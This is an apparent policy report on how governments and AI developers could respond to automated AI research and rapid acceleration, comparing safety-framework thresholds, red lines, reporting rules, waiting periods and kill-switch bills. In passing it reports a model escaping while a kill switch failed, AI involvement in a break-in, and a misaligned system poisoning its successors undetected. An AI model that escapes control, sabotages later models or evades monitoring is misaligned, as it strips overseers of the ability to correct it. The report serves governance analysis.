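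A limit on the pace of AI progress is hard to write because someone has to measure that pace. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with perplexity as the main measure alongside other tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare. The proposed limits also apply to the level of ability rather than its rate of increase, so a company could reach a fixed limit slowly or quickly. However, OpenAI would raise the limits as safety methods improve.

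A waiting period avoids the measurement problem, since it requires only dates and a definition of a new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, by Gupta, reports that he compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. The waiting period applies specifically to automation, but its purpose is to control speed.

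Amodei evidently doesn't think a speed limit on self-improvement is enough by itself, since the summary of his five proposals in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists it separately from the general pacing of frontier models. This makes sense, because a company could observe the wait and still advance quickly by other means, or reach a dangerous level of ability without ever using AI for research and so never trigger the wait.

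### Speed in the developers' own frameworks

Developers have already written the speed argument into their safety policies. The clearest example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which since April 2025 has had a category for AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI separated self-improvement from a broader category, "model autonomy", because rapid acceleration that is hard to track could have severe consequences that are hard to predict.

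OpenAI applies five criteria before it tracks a category this closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Research automation fits these criteria awkwardly because faster research causes deaths only in combination with some other danger.

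OpenAI also has a looser group of "research categories", which includes abilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine its safeguards. If speed were the only concern, automation would seem to belong in that group. OpenAI presumably put it in the stricter one because an explosion might be impossible to reverse.

The category has two levels. A model reaches the *High* level if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The *Critical* level is for fully automated research. A company can recognise it early, when an AI agent does research better than people, or late, when a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of one generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that speed.

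Other developers use similar conditions:

| Developer | Condition about speed | Condition about the work AI can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | An AI research scientist better than people |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress within one year | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's work |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Progress "substantially" faster than historical rates | Full automation of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

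Anthropic's 2024 policy measured progress in effective compute and put average growth at about 35-fold a year, or roughly a thousandfold over two years. Because effective compute includes chips, a company could in principle reach the threshold by buying enough of them, without any automation. This is consistent with the timing argument, but it shows that the threshold is about pace. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", so it keeps more discretion than the other two.

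The wording of OpenAI's framework may soon change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting it. The April 2025 definitions of self-improvement were probably still in force on 1 September, because OpenAI applied the existing thresholds that day when it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

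### Thresholds that react too late

The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the late sign comes far too late. It estimates that OpenAI could make about three years' worth of progress before crossing the line, in roughly seven months at five times the normal pace. It compares OpenAI's line unfavourably with Anthropic's twofold threshold.

In the published case of the worked example, the pace t months after full automation is 1/(1 − t/19) times today's. As a rough check, the next table shows when different triggers would take effect, counting only software progress and using today's pace as the baseline.

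| Trigger | Months after full automation | Pace at that point, compared with today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pace reaches twice today's | 9.5 | 2 |
| The past 12 months contain two years' worth of progress | 15 | 5 |
| Pace reaches five times today's | 15 | 5 |
| Pace stays at five times today's or more for three months | 18 | over 20 |

A twofold threshold isn't necessarily early, as the second row shows. If a company averages progress over the past year, the slow early months pull the average down, and by the time it has doubled, the current pace is five times today's. Anthropic's 2024 wording partly avoided this by also counting projected progress. OpenAI's threshold might be reached somewhat sooner than the table suggests, because its baseline is 2024 and progress may have sped up since. The last row is close to the point where the formula breaks down, so "over 20" means only that the pace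 would be very high.

This is the best argument for including automation itself in the rules. In the table, full automation comes at month 0 and partial automation earlier, so measuring how much research AI does can give a warning that measuring speed cannot. It would also produce false alarms, since in some cases automation would not lead to acceleration.

The forum post also criticizes OpenAI for not defining a "generational improvement" or "several months", and points out that self-improvement was the only category in the safety report on GPT-5.5, an earlier model, with no outside evaluators. It proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's time horizon passes two months and that an independent body do the measuring. Independent measurement would help, but two months is about 340 hours of work, far above the 16 hours at which METR's measurements became unreliable.

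A Critical level may also restrict a company less than it appears to. In both the self-improvement and cybersecurity categories, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. When Astra became Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI prepared to release it with stronger protections. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged the model and decided that the protections were adequate.

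### What the interviewed researchers thought of red lines

The interviews by Field and colleagues show how hard it is to choose a threshold. The researchers asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Interviewees were divided, and even supporters of red lines saw serious problems with them.

According to a forecasting researcher, one of these problems is that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it tracks the danger of an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's two signs of the Critical level illustrate this. One is a fivefold speedup, which can be measured at least roughly, but the number five is arbitrary and some fivefold speedups might be harmless. The other is an AI scientist better than people, which is closer to the real worry but has no agreed test.

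Others worried about enforcement. A researcher at a frontier company thought checking compliance would be "a nightmare", and some interviewees thought it would require unjustifiable surveillance. Ordinary software tools also improve other software, so a ban on self-improvement could cover compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions for a chip.

The third problem is timing, since a red line set too early blocks useful work and one set too late does nothing. One researcher expected that companies might fully automate AI research and find it "not that big of a deal", which would make an early ban look silly. A former frontier researcher gave the best defence of red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A simple fixed rule will sometimes be wrong, but it is harder for companies to argue their way around it.

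Many interviewees preferred transparency, and five clearly said they would choose it over rigid thresholds. They wanted companies to report on automation, reveal more about internal use and keep meaningful human oversight.

The survey is weaker evidence of how many researchers are worried. Field and colleagues write that 20 of the 25 identified research automation as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Using a chart in the same study, Bodkin and colleagues count only 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Neither number is exact, because an AI model sorted the interviews into the chart's levels and one author coded the broader themes alone.

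The sample is not representative either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, many of whom they had found through the literature on self-improvement or personal contacts. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies. They were generally more convinced than the nine academics, perhaps because they saw progress first-hand or because people who believe in rapid progress join such companies. The interviews also predate most of the automation and all of the break-ins described in this report. Given these limits, the reasons the researchers gave are more useful than the count.

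### Reporting, or duties as well?

A threshold must be more precise when crossing it has stricter consequences for a company. A rough threshold is enough to trigger a quarterly report, because a false alarm takes up only some staff time. But a false alarm that triggers a halt could set research back by months, including research on safety and medicine. The problems that the interviewees raised are therefore much more serious for strict duties than for reporting.

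Timing is a strong reason for reporting, because the earlier a government learns that research is speeding up, the longer it has to act. It is also a reason to pass emergency powers before anyone needs them. A government could take either step without believing that automation is dangerous in itself, and both would be useful if some other danger came first.

IFP takes roughly this position. It proposes eventually setting thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer. For now, IFP recommends only preparatory measures that have few downsides, or bring other benefits, even if automated research proves harmless. It also suggests that agreeing on thresholds could help people who disagree about the future to compromise.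 Someone who expects no explosion loses little by accepting a rule they think will never apply.

In September OpenAI proposed a category with even lighter obligations. It wants international standards for measuring progress towards self-improvement, for human oversight of automated research and for incident reports. These standards would not automatically require licences or approval before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. A company that expects to be regulated has an interest in lighter obligations, but the proposal is reasonable as a response to the timing problem.

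Stricter duties need a reason beyond speed. Acceleration also brings medicines and defences sooner, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that the order of arrival could matter more than speed. For example, if AI could forecast attacks before it could help with biological weapons, faster research might leave people safer at each level of danger. A duty to stop would make more sense if it applied only when the necessary defences or safeguards were missing.

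Legislators could also build speed into the categories they already have. If a company must test for dangerous abilities every six months, its software improves by about 1.3 doublings between tests at today's pace, but would improve by about 13 at ten times that pace. A rule that required new tests after every doubling would keep up. At the tenfold pace, however, tests would be due every two weeks, the same amount of time Anthropic gave METR to run five tasks. If the company had to wait for the results, the rule would limit the pace of improvement.

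Special powers over research also carry risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. IFP wants to avoid rules that penalise cautious companies or create an agency that officials are likely to misuse. Any strong regulation of AI carries these risks, but a vague threshold increases them because it gives officials more room to decide whom the rule covers.

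### When speed and supervision come apart

Timing is only half of the case for a category. Failing supervision is a separate reason, and either problem could occur without the other:

| | Supervision holds | Supervision fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Modest acceleration** | Rules for particular harms, with reports on automation in case the pace changes | Duties on automated research: human understanding, audits, monitoring |
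| **Strong acceleration** | A limit on pace, and measures prepared for several dangers at once | Both sets of measures, and the strongest case for a halt |

If acceleration is modest but supervision fails, the argument from speed barely applies, because legislators have as much time as they have today. But a model that does research could plant a flaw in its successor, deliberately or not, and the staff might not notice. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of later ones in this way. Extra time wouldn't help anyone who had no warning of the flaw.

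Unlike the speed argument, this argument also applies specifically to automation. If a company doubled its pace by hiring more people, those people would still understand at least their own part of the work. People stop understanding the research only when AI does it. This concern would lead to duties such as keeping staff who understand the important contributions, testing whether monitoring works and restricting what AI systems may change without approval. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would impose such a duty. They note that the other proposed conditions for a pause concern a model's abilities, evidence of misalignment or the resources a company uses, and that none requires people to show they understand the work.

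A threshold based on whether a team can explain what it built is also easier to justify than one based on speed. A fivefold speedup is a proxy for danger, whereas a team's inability to explain its own work is itself a failure of supervision. Auditors would still have to judge how much understanding is enough, and a company might dispute their judgement, but regulators would not have to guess how much acceleration society can bear.

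OpenAI's reasoning relies more on oversight than the fivefold threshold suggests. In its framework, the company justifies the Critical level by the danger that research could accelerate until "our current oversight practices are insufficient". In a September post, it wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that the decision must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman's limits would start from the same concern. To pass the first, a company would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

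In the opposite case, staff understand each model and can stop it, but new abilities reach the world faster than hospitals, software firms or courts can adapt. Audits of research teams would find nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues add that a state with a modest military lead could turn it into a decisive one, and that rivals who expected this might threaten to strike first. Good supervision inside the company does not prevent that, and could make the AI a more reliable tool for anyone who wants to seize power. The remedy in this case is to limit the pace of progress or prepare better outside the company, and neither requires a separate risk category for automation.

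Some people would draw the line at a level of ability instead. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system with exactly the goals its developers intended could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, wants to ban "AI too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. On this view, it matters little how fast such a system arrives or whether people or AI did the research. A category for automated research would be useful mainly as a sign that systems were getting close to the banned level.

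Rules on supervision would also limit speed, because a company whose staff had to understand every important contribution could not speed up just by running more agents. This would slow a runaway loop without anyone having to measure its speed, though how much would depend on how strict the auditors were.

A limit on pace does much less for supervision. During a 90-day wait, staff could study the new model, look for flaws and repair their monitoring tools, as Amodei hopes. But they could instead spend the wait preparing data for the next model, in which case they would understand the new one no better.

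## Which rules could act quickly enough?

A law takes a year or more to pass, so a new law does little to fix slow institutions unless it creates something that works faster than lawmaking. Each proposal has two response times, the time it takes to put the measure in place and the time it takes to use it afterwards. Both depend on what people must settle beforehand and who has the power to act.

Little time remains to put measures in place. Suppose Congress starts work in January 2027 and companies fully automate AI research at the end of 2028, which Clark thinks is more likely than not. A law that took as long as California's would apply from January 2028, and one that took as long as New York's would apply from November 2028, just before full automation. A law that took as long as the EU's rules for general-purpose models (44 months) would apply from September 2030, after the eighth doubling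 of software quality in the published case. If full automation came a year earlier, even a law as fast as California's would only just be in time.

### Reports on automation

Reporting rules need the least preparation. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report standard indicators to officials and outside auditors. Some indicators would help estimate how likely an explosion is, such as how a company divides its research budget among people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Others would show whether an explosion had begun, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems produce. Companies would also report how they supervise their internal systems and how they decide to use them more widely.

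Officials would have to define the indicators beforehand, but companies already track several of them. Reports would shorten only the noticing stage, and only if they arrived often enough. As with tests for dangerous abilities, a rule could tie the reports to progress instead of fixed dates.

IFP wants companies to publish figures on automation voluntarily. It would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave. This is gentler on companies, but a company whose research suddenly accelerated would have strong commercial reasons to stop publishing, just when the figures mattered most. Anthropic has already redacted much of METR's evidence on commercial grounds.

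IFP describes two relevant bills in Congress, both from the summer of 2026. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to a standalone category, because a company would have to report an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. But the word "unprompted" could make this duty very narrow. AI systems do research at Anthropic and OpenAI because people tell them to, so a company might automate nearly all of its AI research without having to report it.

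Someone in government also has to understand the reports. The natural candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department unit that tests models. IFP wants it to have at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, with a direct line to a senior official. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would establish it in law and give it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The same draft would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. State legislatures have so far passed AI laws faster than anyone else, so the bill would block the fastest source of such rules while Congress itself remained slow.

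### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that within a year an incident like the one at Hugging Face could end with AI "taking over the entire internet", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

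Anthropic has since promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, which is the most concrete result so far. OpenAI's record is harder to judge, because the review that METR and Redwood Research published in October described a pilot from earlier in the year. Coordination on pace has produced only competing proposals, such as Amodei's waiting period and Altman and Brockman's limits. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law, so they would probably need a government's permission first. On the third step, the United States and China have agreed to talk and to set up a channel for incidents, but they have not agreed to any limits.

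Embedded evaluators can start quickly, since a company needs only a contract that settles what they may see and publish. Once inside, they could notice within days a change that an outside group might miss for months. But this helps only if they can tell someone who can act, which under a voluntary arrangement is usually the company itself.

Chan and colleagues compare embedded evaluators to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors and to federal bank examiners. Both work for agencies that can order a reactor to shut down or a bank to change its practices. IFP suggests that CAISI place its own staff inside AI companies. This would give the government direct knowledge and might not need a new law if the companies agreed, but CAISI would still have no power to stop anything.

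### The Institute for Progress and its if-then rule

IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to turn the idea of pacing into a policy. Its first edition, a response to the open letter published nine days earlier, divided the letter's case into three claims: that companies are close to full automation, that automation would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace is a good response. The report found some empirical support for the first claim but described the other two as hard to measure and more dependent on qualitative arguments.

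Despite these doubts, they think the government should prepare, because the harms could be serious and because a frightened public might otherwise demand crude measures. Their example is a proposed ban on new data centres, which would slow AI research but also cut off computing power for everything else. The second reason is a useful addition to the argument from speed, because an unprepared legislature may still act quickly but will probably act badly.

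IFP interprets "pacing" as an if-then rule. If a company crossed a threshold for severe risk, it would get incentives to move staff and chips to safer uses, which could include protecting society against misuse and spreading existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

Any measure that the government adopts now should meet five criteria:

- It targets only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
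- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the risks never appear.
- It doesn't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

These criteria mostly guard against doing too much. They don't cover whether a measure would work in time, and the if-then rule is weak on that point. IFP wants CAISI to draft guidelines that include the thresholds, the level of human oversight and the split of resources between capability and safety research. It does not ask the government or the companies to commit to them, and crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources. Those considering it would then have to find the money for incentives and agree on who gets it, and Congress might have to approve it.

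The rule could work faster if the parties agreed on the consequences beforehand. IFP already suggests that CAISI sign contracts with developers, for example to subsidise computing power for safety teams. The same contracts could specify how many chips a company would move, and what it would receive in return, on the day it crossed a threshold.

### When a trigger rests on poor evidence

Accurate measurement matters much more when a rule's consequence is automatic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose a regulator measures a company's pace every quarter with about this much error, and that such a range contains the true value nine times out of ten. Suppose also that the trigger is twice the earlier pace and the company's true pace is a steady 1.5 times.

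Each reading then has about a 13% chance of crossing the trigger by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 42%. Requiring two high readings in a row cuts this to about 5% but delays the response by a quarter. In the published case, the pace rises from five times today's to more than twenty times in about three months, so that quarter could matter more than all the earlier ones. The errors may not be independent, though. If the method is biased, the second reading will probably repeat the mistake.

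A regulator could respond to a first high reading with a smaller step, such as sending inspectors, and order a halt only after a second high reading. It could then act sooner without imposing a halt on weak evidence, provided the inspectors already have the right to enter.

### Caps and waiting periods

Some limits need no decision at the time. One condition that Chan and colleagues suggest for continued development is a limit on how much capabilities may grow in a given period. The table shows what such a cap would do in the published case if it applied from the start and the company obeyed it.

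| Rule | Months from full automation to the eighth doubling |
| --- | --- |
| No cap | 17 |
| No faster than twice today's pace | about 22 |
| No faster than today's pace | 36 |

A cap at twice today's pace has no effect for the first nine or ten months. After that it gains about five months, too short to draft and pass most laws but long enough to use existing powers. The cap also needs a unit of capability that companies cannot easily manipulate, and the regulator would face the measurement errors described above.

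A compulsory wait before a company uses a new model for research, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, probably has the shortest response time of all the proposals for limiting speed. Once legislators had defined a new model, nobody would have to decide anything during an acceleration, and an embedded evaluator could check the dates. Anthropic has already begun a voluntary 14-day wait. The drawback of a fixed rule is that it applies equally to harmless and dangerous models.

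### Orders to stop

Several bills would give officials the power to halt AI systems, or would halt them by default. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Companies would also have to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown but would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

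Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes prison terms of up to 20 years for people who break the rules and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

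Ro Khanna, whose district covers part of Silicon Valley, supports that bill and has planned one of his own, the Human Control Over AI Act. At the end of September he had shared a summary with CNBC but had not yet introduced it. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), Khanna's bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier company would report directly to it.

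| Bill | What people must settle beforehand | Who can act | How soon once it is law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Which systems it covers, what "catastrophic harm" means, and working shutdown controls | The secretary of homeland security | Perhaps days, if someone raises the alarm |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | What counts as advanced AI and as superintelligence | Nobody has to act for the pause to apply | At once |
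| Human Control Over AI Act | What counts as self-improvement | Nobody has to act for the ban to apply; a new agency can lift it | At once |

The Kill Switch Act suits a sudden emergency, such as a model that has escaped. It is much less suited to an acceleration of AI research inside a company, because there may be no single dangerous system to shut down and no moment when the harm becomes obvious. The Act also depends on shutdown controls that work, and OpenAI's kill switch reportedly failed during the escape in September. Regular tests of the switch may therefore matter more than the legal power to order its use.

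Most rules let a company carry on until the government acts, so delay favours the company. The two bills that ban by default would instead make the company wait until the government is ready. This would protect the public from a slow agency and give developers a strong reason to help the agency get started.

The pause on advanced AI could also last for years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau took a year to open, and its main mortgage rules took effect only in January 2014. A new AI agency might take as long, and the pause would last the whole time. If research automation turned out to be harmless, the country would have given up several years of progress. The pause therefore fails IFP's test that a measure should do little harm if the risks never appear.

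The definitions are also hard to apply. Sanders and Casar's summary counts a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Current models already outscore doctoral experts on some scientific tests, so a court might have to decide whether the ban applies to products that millions of people use. The alternative definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". This is closer to the real worry, but nobody knows how to test for that ability.

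Khanna's ban could have the opposite problem. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he describes self-improving AI as AI that people no longer train, and says nobody can build it yet. Under that definition, a company whose AI did 95% of the research could continue as long as a few people stayed involved. The part of the bill about models that change their own shutdown controls is more promising, because auditors could look for specific changes in the code.

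### Congress after the elections

None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that dozens of lawmakers had new proposals but that there was little sign Congress would pass any. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, hoped that any guardrails would be voluntary, and Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*). Trump had earlier favoured kill switches, so a narrow bill such as Lieu and Moran's may have a better chance than a new agency.

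As a result of the November elections, different parties will control Congress and the White House from January, so bills that Johnson would have blocked may get a vote. But Trump can veto them, and an override takes two thirds of both chambers, so mainly bills with substantial support in both parties could become law. The Democrat Amy Klobuchar has been drafting a bill that might qualify, and she hopes the Republican Ted Cruz will support it. It would require developers to test models with government experts, but it addresses nuclear and biological threats, and research automation would be at most a side issue.

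The alternative is to reorganise Congress first. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* makes this case for automated AI R&D, which the think tank considers dangerous and urgent enough to need decisive action. A joint select committee has members from both chambers and a single task. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a Senate-only version to begin with the next Congress, and Senator Ben Ray Luján made a similar request on 24 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Luján argues that AI falls under so many committees that none develops the necessary expertise.

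He is right about the problem, but it is unclear whether a committee would save time. Earlier working groups on AI produced little beyond road maps, and some incoming committee leaders already oppose a special panel. Its speed would depend largely on its powers. In August 2011 Congress created a joint committee on the federal deficit and guaranteed its proposals a quick vote without amendments. The members failed to agree by their November deadline, so the procedure went unused.

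A committee that only held hearings would add a stage before legislation. If it had the 2011 committee's fast procedure, it could more usefully draft an emergency law while there is time to debate it, and hold it ready for a vote. Congress would still have to agree during the emergency, but on a text that members had already read.

### Plans and tools that need no new law

A government can prepare some measures on its own authority. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for several scenarios of extreme AI progress, including mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI systems, as well as war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. IFP similarly thinks its guidelines are mainly useful for planning for the "day after" explosive growth, because officials and companies would already have worked through the choices once.

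One of the more practical ideas is for governments to agree on procedures with data centre operators for pausing particular AI research jobs. That would be a much smaller step than shutting down a company, since its customers could keep using existing models. The operator would need to know which jobs were research, who could give the order and how to confirm that it was genuine. These procedures take months to arrange but could then be used almost immediately. However, several developers run their own data centres, and a government would have less leverage over an operator that is also the company it wants to restrain.

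Chan and colleagues also want governments to use AI systems in policy work, which might shorten some stages of lawmaking. Lawyers and translators took most of the eight months between the political deal on the EU's AI Act and its entry into force, and better tools could plausibly have cut their work to weeks. With AI, an agency that must answer thousands of comments on a draft rule could sort them in a day. AI could do little to shorten the stages in which people have to agree. Opponents of a rule could also use AI to send an agency far more comments, and better ones, than it gets now.

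Using AI in government also makes governments dependent on the companies they want to regulate. If an official uses a developer's model to assess that developer's safety report, the choice of model creates a conflict of interest. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments publish information about how their AI systems should behave, or require the systems to follow the law. They also suggest giving citizens and civil-society groups access to capable AI, so that outsiders can detect and challenge misuse. This access matters most if legislatures and courts remain slow while the executive speeds up.

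### Who might abuse a quick power

A power that one person can use within hours is also easy to abuse. The Kill Switch Act would give it to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time, and the vague term "catastrophic harm" would make it easier to punish one company and spare its rivals. This risk exists whichever party is in power, because later presidents would inherit the law.

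Legislators could limit abuse of the power without making it much slower to use. For example, the law could make an order expire after 30 days unless a court renewed it, and require the secretary to publish the reasons and a technical finding by CAISI. A company would then lose a month at most to a bad order. These details take time to negotiate, which is a reason to start before an emergency.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that private organisations, rather than officials, write safety standards and audit the developers who choose to join. A government commission would license these organisations and could withdraw the licence of any that ignored violations. Developers who pass would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the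 models.

Private organisations could revise a standard as soon as a new model made it obsolete, without the procedural steps that slow down American agencies, and no single official could use these organisations to punish a company. But Ball's plan suits research automation less well than it suits public products. It rewards developers with protection from lawsuits involving customers, and a model that a company uses only for its own research has no customers. A developer could also choose the most lenient organisation, or refuse to join. For companies near full automation, a legislature would probably have to make the audits compulsory. Ball's name is also on *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), a long paper on auditing frontier developers that Chan and colleagues cite when they suggest embedded auditors.

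### Delayed benefits and rivals who do not stop

Any effective limit on pace also delays medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. IFP responds that companies could use the diverted staff and chips to develop applications of existing AI, so the public might see more benefits in the short run. This is plausible for a few months or years, but some benefits need more capable models and would arrive later.

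The harm from a mistaken halt depends on how long it lasts and how fast research was moving. A one-month halt delays later results by about a month at any speed, because researchers can resume where they stopped, but at ten times today's pace it would delay many more results. Short halts with a fixed end are therefore much easier to justify on weak evidence than a pause that lasts until an agency is ready.

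The most influential objection in Washington is about China. Johnson rejected an emergency session in September because "we will lose the race to China", the Los Angeles Times reported. IFP partly agrees. It thinks the United States could probably enforce limits on its own companies today through ordinary legal action, but that acting alone might put them behind Chinese rivals.

How long one country can wait without falling behind depends on its lead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is roughly the American lead, a 14-day wait would use up little of it. A 90-day wait would use up most of it if rivals kept going, and a second would more than exhaust it. Rivals also learn from the leader, though, so they might slow down somewhat. IFP wants to lengthen the lead with tighter controls on chips and the machines that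 make them, which would allow more time for caution. But China would probably see the controls as hostile, and they could make an agreement on limits harder to reach.

Khanna wants a treaty with China that bans self-improving AI and monitors the leading laboratories. He argues that Beijing has even more to fear from systems it cannot control, because its society is more closed. That gives China a reason to want the ban, but each country would still need a way to check that the other was obeying it. The research is mostly digital, and a government could hide it more easily than a missile site.

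Verification therefore takes longer to prepare than any other part of a treaty. IFP wants CAISI and industry to build a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify, and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor another country's computing power without its cooperation. Chan and colleagues also call for verification tools, citing *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. They cite it again in suggesting that countries make clear whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. Such threats could be ready sooner than any treaty, but a government that couldn't verify what its rival was doing might carry one out by mistake.
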